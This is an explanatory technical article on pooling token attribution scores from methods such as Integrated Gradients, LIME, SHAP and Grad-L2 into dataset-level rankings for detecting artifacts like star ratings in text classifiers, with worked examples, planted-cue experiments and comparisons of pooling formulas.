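# Pooling token attributions into dataset-level rankings, and reading explanations that look meaningless

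## Token attributions, dataset artifacts and why scores are pooled

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless comments. Many classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from thousands of labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rules they learn. Attribution methods recover some information about those rules. Models process text in units called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For one text and one prediction, an attribution method gives each token an attribution score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Pooling combines the scores from many texts into one score per token. Sorting the tokens by that score gives a pooled ranking, usually one per class, which people use mainly to look for accidental cues in the training data.

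Take the review "A dull plot, but great acting. 8/10". Suppose a classifier gives it a 0.92 probability of being positive, and would give an empty text 0.50. An attribution method has to divide the difference of 0.42 among the tokens, and might do it like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | A | dull | plot | , | but | great | acting | . | 8 | / | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
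| Score | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A positive score means that the token pushed the prediction towards "positive", and a negative score means that it pushed the other way. Here "great" and "dull" cancel out, and the three tokens of the star rating supply 0.32 of the 0.42. Anyone who wants a model that understands prose would want to know how often it relies mostly on the rating.

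### Where the scores come from

The methods that need the least computation use the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. Developers take the size of the gradient as the score, or multiply the gradient by the input first. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that these scores can miss a feature that matters. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

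Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gets around flat spots by starting from a baseline x′, an uninformative input such as a vector of zeros, and adding up gradients along the straight line from there to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Other paths between the same two points also preserve that sum, according to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), so completeness does not require a straight line.

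LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words from a text and record the model's output on each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and use its coefficients as the words' scores.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a base value (the average prediction before any token is visible), reveal the tokens one at a time, and record how much each changes the expected output. A token's score is its average change over all possible orderings. Most texts have far too many orderings to try, so in practice people use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values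 with a weighted regression.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both produce scores that add up to a fixed total, but they can divide that total differently. Sundararajan et al. consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over orderings of the inputs, the approach behind SHAP, gives each input half. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer, and a pooled ranking depends on which method its maker chose.

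*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) produces a rule instead of scores. It searches for a small set of words, called an anchor, that keeps the prediction the same with a probability of at least 0.95 when the other words are swapped for similar ones. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad" together.

Researchers still work with these older methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares LIME, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP on BERT, a language model commonly adapted for classification, and on its 2024 successor, ModernBERT.

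### Artifacts, and models that rely on them

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact by comparing two distributions. D is the distribution that the training examples come from, and D* is the ideal distribution for the task we want the model to learn. Let f(x) be 1 if text x has some feature and 0 if it does not. The feature is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*. Sampling from D* is usually far too expensive, so in practice somebody has to imagine it, for example as texts from the setting where the model will run, labelled by well-trained experts.

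*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) helped popularize the word "artifact" in this sense. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and often used words like "nobody" or "no" to produce a contradiction quickly. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of the test labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common class.

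"Nobody" is a single-token artifact (Pezeshkpour and colleagues call these "granular") because the presence of that one token is the whole cue. SNLI also has abstract artifacts, which are patterns over the input. For example, workers often made entailed hypotheses by cutting words from the premise, so short hypotheses tend to be entailed and long ones neutral. A list of tokens has no obvious way to represent hypothesis length.

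All of this describes data, whereas artifact reliance means that a trained model uses an artifact in its predictions. A model can ignore an artifact that its dataset contains. Whether something counts as an artifact also depends on the task, as the IMDB dataset, a standard collection of film reviews with positive or negative labels, illustrates. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, searched it for expressions like "3 out of 10" and found them in at least 12% of reviews, spread evenly over the two labels. These expressions are artifacts only if the task is to infer sentiment from prose, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume. For someone who just wants to sort reviews into positive and negative, they are excellent evidence.

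Reliance takes an experiment on a model. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a program that looks for small edits that flip a prediction. For one warm review that ended in "7/10", the program changed the rating to "4/10", and the classifier switched to negative with all the praise still in place. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tried 100 reviews that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of a BERT classifier's predictions. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r flipped 34%. So the classifier could mostly manage without the rating, but a misleading one overrode the prose in about a third of the reviews. (How well attribution methods find these ratings is a separate matter, for later sections.)

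### Why one explanation at a time is not enough

A single explanation is sometimes enough to expose a dataset artifact. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out messages. One LIME explanation showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%, not much better than chance.

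That cue was common and obvious, but others are rarer and harder to notice. If a cue occurs in 12% of texts, someone who reads explanations for 20 random texts has about an 8% chance of missing it. If it occurs in 1% of texts, someone who reads 100 explanations still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Reading every explanation is impractical, since the IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews and spending half a minute on each would take over 200 hours.

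Finding the cue in one explanation does not settle much either. Ebert and colleagues ask what to conclude when "not" gets a very high score in one contradiction. The model may treat "not" as a sign of contradiction whatever the context, or "not" may have mattered in that sentence for good reasons. A handful of examples may be unrepresentative, and a developer who generalizes from them can form a false belief about the model. In an example from the paper on anchors, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a "not bad" sentence. A user who applied that weight to a "not good" sentence would predict the model's behaviour wrongly. The explanation was accurate where LIME computed it, but it doesn't show how far beyond that it applies.

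*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Pooling scores into a ranking is an attempt to build a global explanation from local ones. In the invented review above, "8" scored 0.22. If "8" also scores high in several hundred other reviews, the model may rely on it systematically; otherwise, the high score was probably specific to that review.

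### Counting without a model

There is a cheaper way to get a ranked list of suspicious tokens, which is to ignore the model and count. The traditional statistic is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(token, class) = log [ p(token, class) / (p(token) × p(class)) ]

PMI is zero when a token and a class occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and it grows as they occur together more often. It works poorly for rare tokens. A word that appears once in the dataset can appear in only one class, so it gets the highest possible PMI for that class. People correct for this with numbers chosen by hand, which don't follow from the theory. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), which applies the method to clinical text, adds 50 and drops tokens with fewer than five occurrences.

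Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace the patches with a significance test, the competency statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the token occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that fall in the class, and p₀ is the share expected if the token carried no information (one half with two balanced classes, one third with three). If a token occurs 400 times in a balanced two-class dataset, 60% of them in positive texts, then z = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.25/400) = 0.1/0.025 = 4, but its PMI, with logarithms to base 2, is only 0.26. A token that occurs five times, always in positive texts, has a much higher PMI of 1 but a lower z of about 2.2, so the two statistics rank these tokens in opposite orders.

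A z of 4 is very impressive for a token chosen in advance, because chance alone produces a value that high only about once in 30,000 tries. But SNLI has a vocabulary of some 28,000 words, so about one of them should score that high even if no word were correlated with the label. Gardner and colleagues correct for this, which raises the threshold to roughly 5. Frequent tokens can pass it with tiny imbalances. A token that occurs 10,000 times in a balanced two-class dataset needs only 52.5% of its occurrences in one class. That is why the top two words for SNLI's neutral class are "for" and "to". Punctuation could not have made the list because Gardner and colleagues removed it before counting.

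More data of the same kind does not remove the bias. Their model assumes a biased annotator who discards a fraction r of the texts that pair a token with the "wrong" label. The token's share in the favoured class then settles at 1/(2 − r), so the 60% in the example corresponds to r = 1/3. Collecting four times as much data leaves the share at 60% and doubles z.

Neither statistic measures whether a model uses the token, because both are calculated without a model. Gardner and colleagues tested this by feeding single words to trained classifiers and comparing, for each class, the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their class by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural, but the contrast suggests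 that models can rely on high-z words to quite different degrees. These statistics can also miss a token that does matter to a model. Ebert and colleagues observe that "3" has a low PMI in IMDB because it appears in both positive and negative reviews, yet it featured prominently in their classifier's attribution scores.

Researchers also disagree about what a high z means for the data. Gardner and colleagues hold that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise, since a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds with the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both words correlate with positive labels, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy"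 flips it. He concludes that a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be causally spurious, and that telling the cases apart takes knowledge of the task. This seems right for artifacts as Pezeshkpour and colleagues define them, because "amazing" would also correlate with praise in any realistic D*. Most of the correlations in a list of high-z tokens may therefore be harmless.

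### Faithful and plausible explanations

Attribution scores have an advantage over counting because they involve the model, but only if they are faithful. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human judges measure plausibility instead. The paper imagines a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

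The reverse mismatch matters more for pooled rankings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that a user who expects content words and sees punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the") may trust the model less. A list headed by "8", "/" and "10" looks meaningless, but it could be quite accurate for a classifier trained on IMDB. A method that has little to do with the model could still produce a reassuring list headed by "awful", "boring" and "worst". When a list looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model or with the attribution method. Akhavan Rahnama calls this uncertainty the "blame problem", and inspecting the list will not resolve it.

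Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because they expect that no method will be strictly faithful, since any explanation simplifies and so loses information. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input but not others. For a pooled ranking, this means checking the method on the model and texts used to produce it.

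## Choosing the texts and computing scores that can be pooled

Two people can pool scores from the same classifier and get quite different rankings, because each must first choose the texts, the output to explain, the attribution method and a way to put the scores on a common scale.

### Which texts to explain

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, wanted keywords for eight kinds of web page, such as how-to guides and discussion threads. They trained a classifier on about two thirds of 38,760 labelled pages, computed scores only for the remaining third, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. Held-out texts are preferable partly because a neural network can memorize its training texts, and scores computed on memorized texts may reveal little about how it treats new ones.

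Memorization sometimes helps. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) encourage their model to overfit small datasets so that the words that distinguish the classes stand out. That makes sense for building a dictionary, one of their aims, but it seems a poor way to find out what a normally trained model does.

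An ordinary test set usually contains the same artifacts as the training set. IMDB's test reviews mention star ratings as often as its training reviews do. The ratings tend to agree with the labels, so relying on them improves the model's test accuracy. In a deliberately difficult validation set, the cue and the label disagree. Pezeshkpour and colleagues created such texts by reversing the star ratings. However, someone has to suspect the cue before building the set, and a list pooled from it describes the model's behaviour on unusual texts.

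Rönnqvist and colleagues pooled only correct predictions, which suits their aim of describing the classes. Their list for how-to pages, for example, starts with "how" and "recipe". They suggest using false predictions for error analysis. A search for artifacts should include correct predictions as well as errors, because a shortcut that usually works will mostly produce correct predictions.

Ebert and colleagues instead took 2,500 test reviews that their classifier had called negative, whatever the true label. Selecting by predicted label is probably the best default for describing a model, since its mistakes are part of its behaviour. A separate list for errors is also useful, but it will be noisier because there are fewer errors to pool. Their classifier was 93% accurate, so it made only about 1,750 errors on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews.

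### Which output to explain, and whether to keep the sign

When a prediction is wrong, explaining the predicted class shows what pulled the model towards its mistake, while explaining the true class shows what evidence for the right answer the model picked up. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used the true class when they compared scores with words that people had highlighted. The predicted class is the natural choice for finding artifacts.

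Developers can explain either the class's probability or its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. In a two-class model with a standard sigmoid function, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change how the tokens rank within that text. But it differs between texts: it is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. If we add up raw probability gradients across texts, a text with p = 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99 and the same logit gradients.

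Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points, each scaled by its own factor, so switching between logits and probabilities can change the order of the tokens. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, an experiment described below in which they planted known cues in the data. In one setting on BERT, Integrated Gradients ranked the cue first in 69% of texts with logits and in under 30% with probabilities.

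Scores can be pooled with their signs or as magnitudes. In the invented review from the introduction, "dull" scored −0.20 and the classifier still predicted "positive". If we pool magnitudes, "dull" adds 0.20 to the list for positive reviews, even though it counted against that prediction. Signed scores avoid this, but a token with large positive scores in some texts and large negative scores in others, as "not" might have, can end up with a sum near zero even though the model depends on it. Some methods, including the one that did best on BERT in the planted-cue experiment, produce only unsigned scores. We can still use them to make one list per predicted class, but we can't assume that every token on the list favours that class.

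### From gradients to words

A model represents each token as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the gradient has one value for each number. Something has to reduce these values to a single score:

- Grad-L2 takes their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Gradient × input multiplies each value by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.
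- Some researchers simply average the gradient values, which lets positive and negative values cancel.

Atanasova and colleagues scored explanation methods on five tests, including faithfulness and agreement with human highlights. For BERT on an inference task, taking the L2 norm of the products of gradient and input gave an overall score of 0.80, while averaging those products gave 0.36.

Models also split many words into pieces, which are hard to read in a list. Suppose "unwatchable" consists of "un" (0.10), "watch" (0.15) and "able" (0.12), and "poor" is a single token with a score of 0.20. Adding the pieces' scores gives "unwatchable" 0.37 and ranks it above "poor". Taking the maximum, as Rönnqvist and colleagues do, gives it 0.15 and ranks it below. A sum preserves the total of SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores, but with unsigned scores it is biased towards words with many pieces.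 A maximum avoids this bias but ignores any piece whose score has the opposite sign.

Not every score can be added up like this. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the squared L2 norm of a gradient is additive. With the plain L2 norm, two pieces with norms of 0.3 and 0.4 make a word with a norm of 0.5 rather than 0.7.

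Keeping the unmerged scores as well helps when looking for artifacts, because merging at spaces turns "7/10" and "8/10" into separate entries and splits evidence that would otherwise be pooled under "/" and "10".

### Putting texts on one scale

Raw scores can differ in size between texts for reasons that have nothing to do with which tokens matter. Take two invented reviews, "A superb soundtrack" and "Superb. 9/10", and suppose that the tokens missing from this table score zero:

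| Token | Review A | Review B | Raw sum | A ÷ 10 | B ÷ 1.3 | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soundtrack | 8.0 | – | 8.0 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| superb | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 9 | – | 1.2 | 1.2 | – | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The raw sum comes almost entirely from review A. The L2 norm of A's scores is √(8² + 6²) = 10, and that of B's is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3. After we divide each review's scores by their norm, "superb" comes first because it matters in both reviews, and "9" moves from last place to second.

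Rönnqvist et al. and Ebert et al. both normalize this way. Ebert et al. first keep only the largest absolute score for each token in a text, so a word that a reviewer repeats five times counts once.

Normalizing inflates small and possibly random scores when no token in a text mattered much. It also discards the size of the effect, so pooling raw SHAP scores is better for measuring how far each token moved the output in total. Dividing by the L2 norm doesn't give every text the same total weight either. A text with 25 equal scores gets 0.2 per token and 5 in total, while a text with 400 equal scores gets 0.05 per token and 20 in total. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores gives every text a total weight of 1.

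Special tokens can distort the normalized scores. BERT adds a CLS marker at the start of each text and a SEP marker at the end, and these can receive large scores although they have no content. If one marker scores 12 and the only two words score 3 and 4, the norm is 13 and the words' normalized scores are 0.23 and 0.31. Without the marker, the norm is 5 and they are 0.6 and 0.8. Deleting the markers from the finished list doesn't correct the words' scores, so the markers have to be removed before normalization.

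*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes special tokens, then divides the remaining scores by the largest absolute value among them. Aghababaei and colleagues use Integrated Gradients and leave special tokens unchanged in the baseline, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for those tokens, which makes their scores zero. Punctuation differs from special tokens because the text's writer put it there, and it may be part of an artifact.

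### Testing methods with planted cues

Bastings and colleagues wanted to know which attribution method would show a developer a shortcut that a model had learned. Normally nobody knows for certain which tokens a neural network used, so they planted the shortcuts themselves. They started from three datasets with two classes each: SST2 (short texts labelled by sentiment, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (texts about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They made each dataset 20% larger by copying random texts, inserting new tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and setting each copy's label by a rule that ignored the rest of the text.

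Under the simplest rule, a single token determines the label. Under the second, that token counts only if the text contains another special token. Under the third, the order of a pair of tokens determines the label. For the two-token rules, some ordinary texts also contain a single special token but keep their original labels, so that a model cannot succeed by noticing one token alone.

Next they checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with planted cues, the models trained on the enlarged datasets got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. So they could treat the planted tokens as the correct answer and measure precision, the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted.

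They ran this on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and rule, with one of the better settings for Integrated Gradients and LIME:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
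| Integrated Gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

Grad-L2 was nearly perfect on BERT. On the LSTM it scored about 0.5 with the two-token rules, which is what a method gets if it finds one token and misses the other. Gradient × input did badly on BERT but found all the single-token cues in the LSTM. Its LSTM score dropped to 0.35 on IMDB when the cue needed a second token. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let signals skip layers.

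Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. LIME found 67% of the single-token cues in toxic comments on BERT with 100 altered copies per text, and 98% with 1,000. For Integrated Gradients on IMDB, changing the baseline from zeros to BERT's mask token raised precision on single-token cues from 0.59 to 0.99. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found only 12–13% of the single-token cues they planted in SST2, which Bastings and colleagues blame on the earlier study's use of averaged gradients.

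The planted cues determined the label completely, which real cues usually don't, and each result comes from a single training run. Ebert and colleagues used Grad-L2 to group 2,500 IMDB reviews by their highest-scoring tokens. One group consisted almost entirely of reviews with star ratings, but it contained only half of the 245 such reviews in the sample. Most of the other reviews with ratings had at most one digit among their five top tokens. Grad-L2 may have missed those ratings, or the classifier may have relied on the prose instead. The second explanation would fit the finding that deleting the rating rarely changes a prediction.

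Atanasova and colleagues also found that the best method varied with the model and the task, although some gradient method always came first or second. But their overall score includes agreement with human highlights, so it partly measures how plausible the explanations are.

LIME can also produce different explanations when it is run repeatedly on the same text. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among the method's main weaknesses. Pooling should average out some of the noise for common tokens, but not for a token that occurs in only three texts.

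### Models that generate text

The planted-cue results date from 2021 and concern classifiers. Most current chatbots are decoder-only language models. They generate an answer one token at a time, so there is no single output to explain, and each generated token becomes part of the input for the next.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the open model OLMoE as it answered 120 factual questions. On average, 29% of the total absolute score went to words the model had already written, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (the standing instructions) and 36% to template tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn. Nguyen warns against concluding from such numbers that the prompt hardly mattered, an error he calls the "self-attribution fallacy". When he held the written words fixed and scored only the prompt,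 the top five prompt tokens overlapped by 56% with the previous five. Switching between the logit, the probability and its logarithm also reordered the prompt tokens, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

We can avoid this problem in a pooled ranking by asking a narrower question. If a language model labels reviews by answering "positive" or "negative", we can explain the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, and score only the tokens of the review. The instructions are the same for every review, and their tokens would otherwise fill the top of the ranking. We also no longer have to make one of Nguyen's choices, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

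Arras and colleagues explain a difference of this kind between two forms of a verb, where the attribution should go to the verb's subject. Tan and colleagues use such differences to study failures, comparing the first wrong token in an answer with a token that would have led the model back towards a correct answer. They could find a clean pair for only 17% of failures on a benchmark of long agent tasks and 41% on mathematics problems, so a list pooled from such pairs would leave out most failures.

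Grad-L2's success on BERT may not carry over to these models. In 60 failures of Qwen3 models, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model dropped its wrong answer. This took an average of 3.7 tokens with plain gradients and 1.7 with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output's value back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to what each part contributed. A simpler variant of LRP took 2.0 tokens, so the choice between the two variants matters much less than using one of them instead of plain gradients.

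Other comparisons are less decisive. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) criticize a common test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, which alone can make it look more faithful. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes all methods keep the same share. After this correction, no method dominated on Llama and Mistral models when the test kept the high-scoring tokens, although Huang and Chan's own method did well when the test removed them.

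When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a prompt token can affect the answer through that reasoning. Attribution scores computed with the reasoning held fixed miss this effect. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the generated tokens. It beat the usual token-by-token attribution in all 40 faithfulness tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average.

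Integrated Gradients can be inaccurate on mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. The selected subnetworks can change abruptly along the path from baseline to input, and the gradient does not capture the resulting jump. Nguyen found that even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the output change it should equal by a median of 47%. When he deleted the top-scoring inputs first, the ranking still beat a random order for 91% of the output tokens. Such scores can be good enough to rank tokens, but their sums are unreliable.

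### Software defaults

Current software sets many of these options by default, without alerting the user. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that offers ten attribution methods for classifiers and generative models. By default, the library explains logits, reports scores for whole words and multiplies gradients by the input. That multiplication distinguishes gradient × input, one of the worst performers on BERT in the planted-cue experiment, from Grad-L2, the best. A user who wants Grad-L2 therefore has to turn the multiplication off and check how the library combines the embedding dimensions.

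Results carry over poorly from one model to another, so the safest way to choose a method is to repeat the planted-cue test on the model in question. For a classifier, this takes one extra training run on data with a few planted tokens.

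## Formulas for turning scores into one ranking

Choosing a pooling formula means deciding how much a token's frequency should count. A word that occurs thousands of times can have a large total score even if it rarely matters, while a word that occurs only once can get a perfect score by chance. The formulas in use differ mainly in which of these two kinds of word they may rank too high.

Suppose a classifier has labelled a few thousand product reviews as complaints, and an attribution method has flagged the tokens that mattered in each one. It flagged "the" in 60 of its 2,000 occurrences, "refund" in 40 of 50, and the rare word "gasket" in 1 of 1. Most people would want "refund" at the top of the ranking. Let A⁺(w) be the number of occurrences of word w that the method flagged, and A⁻(w) the number it did not flag, counting only texts the model put in the class of interest.

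*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) pools flags of this kind. It applies the anchors method to one token at a time, using a language model to supply replacement words, and flags each token that preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability τ. Most of the rules below also work with graded scores from LIME or SHAP, if we sum absolute scores instead of flags.

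| Rule | "the" | "refund" | "gasket" | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 40 | 1 | the |
| Square root of the sum | 7.75 | 6.32 | 1.00 | the |
| Average per occurrence | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | gasket |
| Probabilistic rule, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.02 | refund |

### Sums

The plain sum is

G_sum(w) = Σᵢ |sᵢ(w)|

where sᵢ(w) is the score of w in text i. With flags this is simply A⁺(w), and it puts "the" first. Every attribution method makes some errors, and 2,000 occurrences of "the" give it 2,000 chances to make one.

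Ribeiro and colleagues take the square root of the sum as a word's importance:

G_sq(w) = √( Σᵢ |sᵢ(w)| )

Taking a square root never changes the order of positive numbers, so this rule always produces the same ranking as the plain sum. The root matters only when somebody adds up the importance of several words, as Ribeiro and colleagues do when choosing which texts to show a user.

A third formula averages the absolute value of each feature's local scores over the data. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) says many common tools offer these averages as "makeshift" global scores. They give the same ranking as the sum, because every sum is divided by the same number of texts. This does little harm with a table of numbers, where every feature has a value in every row, but with text it favours common words, as the sum does.

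People also use the bottom of such a ranking to decide which features a model ignores. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this inference can fail even when the mean absolute SHAP value is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the data have two features and lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because SHAP replaces hidden features with values from other data points, which creates combinations that never occur in the data. The function's values at those combinations can cancel out the feature's effect at the real points.

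They found this function with an optimization program, so a trained classifier may rarely behave this way. To fix the problem, they propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. A small average then guarantees that the feature has little effect. This works better for tables than for text, because shuffling words independently across reviews makes the reviews incoherent.

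### Averages

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, object that the sum assumes that words which occur more often matter more. They propose an average instead. Mor and colleagues write it for flags as

G_av(w) = A⁺(w) / (A⁺(w) + A⁻(w))

This drops "the" to 0.03, but "gasket" comes first with a perfect 1.00. A large dataset contains thousands of words that occur once, and the method will flag some of them by chance, so they can fill the top of the list. Averaging also works well only if a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, because a word that is decisive in one kind of text and irrelevant elsewhere gets a mediocre score.

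The choice of denominator can greatly change a word's average score. Mor and colleagues divide by all occurrences of a word, whereas the original formula divides only by the number of texts in which the word's score is not zero. LIME often keeps only a few words per explanation and gives the rest zero. A word that scores 0.5 in one text and zero in 99 others therefore averages 0.5 under the original formula and 0.005 under Mor and colleagues' formula. The original formula is useless for yes-or-no flags, because every word flagged at least once scores 1.

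### Weighting by class

The other proposal by van der Linden and colleagues favours words that point to a single class. For each word, it computes G_sq separately in every class c and divides by the total over the classes, which gives shares h(w, c). The Shannon entropy of these shares measures how evenly the word's importance is spread:

H(w) = −Σ_c h(w, c) log h(w, c)

G_h(w, c) = [1 − (H(w) − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] × G_sq(w, c)

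H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies across all words. A word whose importance falls entirely in one class has zero entropy and keeps its full score.

Suppose the only other class is praise, where the method flags "the" 15 times and never flags "refund" or "gasket". The square roots for "the" are 7.75 and 3.87, so its shares are ⅔ and ⅓ and its entropy is 0.92 bits. If the entropies in the vocabulary run from 0 to the two-class maximum of 1 bit, "the" keeps only 8% of its score and falls to 0.63, behind "refund" at 6.32 and "gasket" at 1.00.

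That is a severe penalty for a word with four fifths of its flags in one class, but it becomes milder with more classes. With 20 classes, the entropy can reach 4.3 bits, and the same word could keep 79% of its score.

The rule does nothing about a common word whose false flags all fall in one class. Mor and colleagues found that words usually appear as anchors in at most one class, so most entropies are very low and the weighting changes little.

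### Ranks

Another approach ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order within each text. The simplest version counts the texts in which a word is among the k highest-scoring tokens:

G_top(w) = number of texts i in which rankᵢ(w) ≤ k

If we treat the flags in the example as places in the top k, this count gives the same order as the sum, with "the" first. The count also depends heavily on text length. With k = 5, the top k includes a quarter of the tokens in a 20-token text but only 2.5% of those in a 200-token text. If "the" occurs once in each of 1,000 texts of 20 tokens and the scores are pure noise, it will still be counted about 250 times, while a token that always ranks sixth will never be counted.

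Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, use the ranks themselves because one enormous SHAP score in a single text can lift a phrase above others that matter in many texts. Their convolutional network has 150 filters, each of which selects the phrase of one to three words that it responds to most strongly. They compute SHAP values for the filters' outputs, assign each value to the phrase that the filter selected, and add the values when several filters select the same phrase.

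For each phrase they then collect the m ranks that fall within the top k and discard the others. Their uniform rank average is

G_URA(w) = [ Σ (k + 1 − r) / k ] / (m + k)

where the sum runs over the m ranks r. The inverse rank average replaces (k + 1 − r)/k with 1/r. With k = 5, a phrase with ranks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/10 = 0.46 from the first formula and 0.40 from the second. The extra k in the denominator holds down rare phrases, so a phrase with a single first place gets only 1/6.

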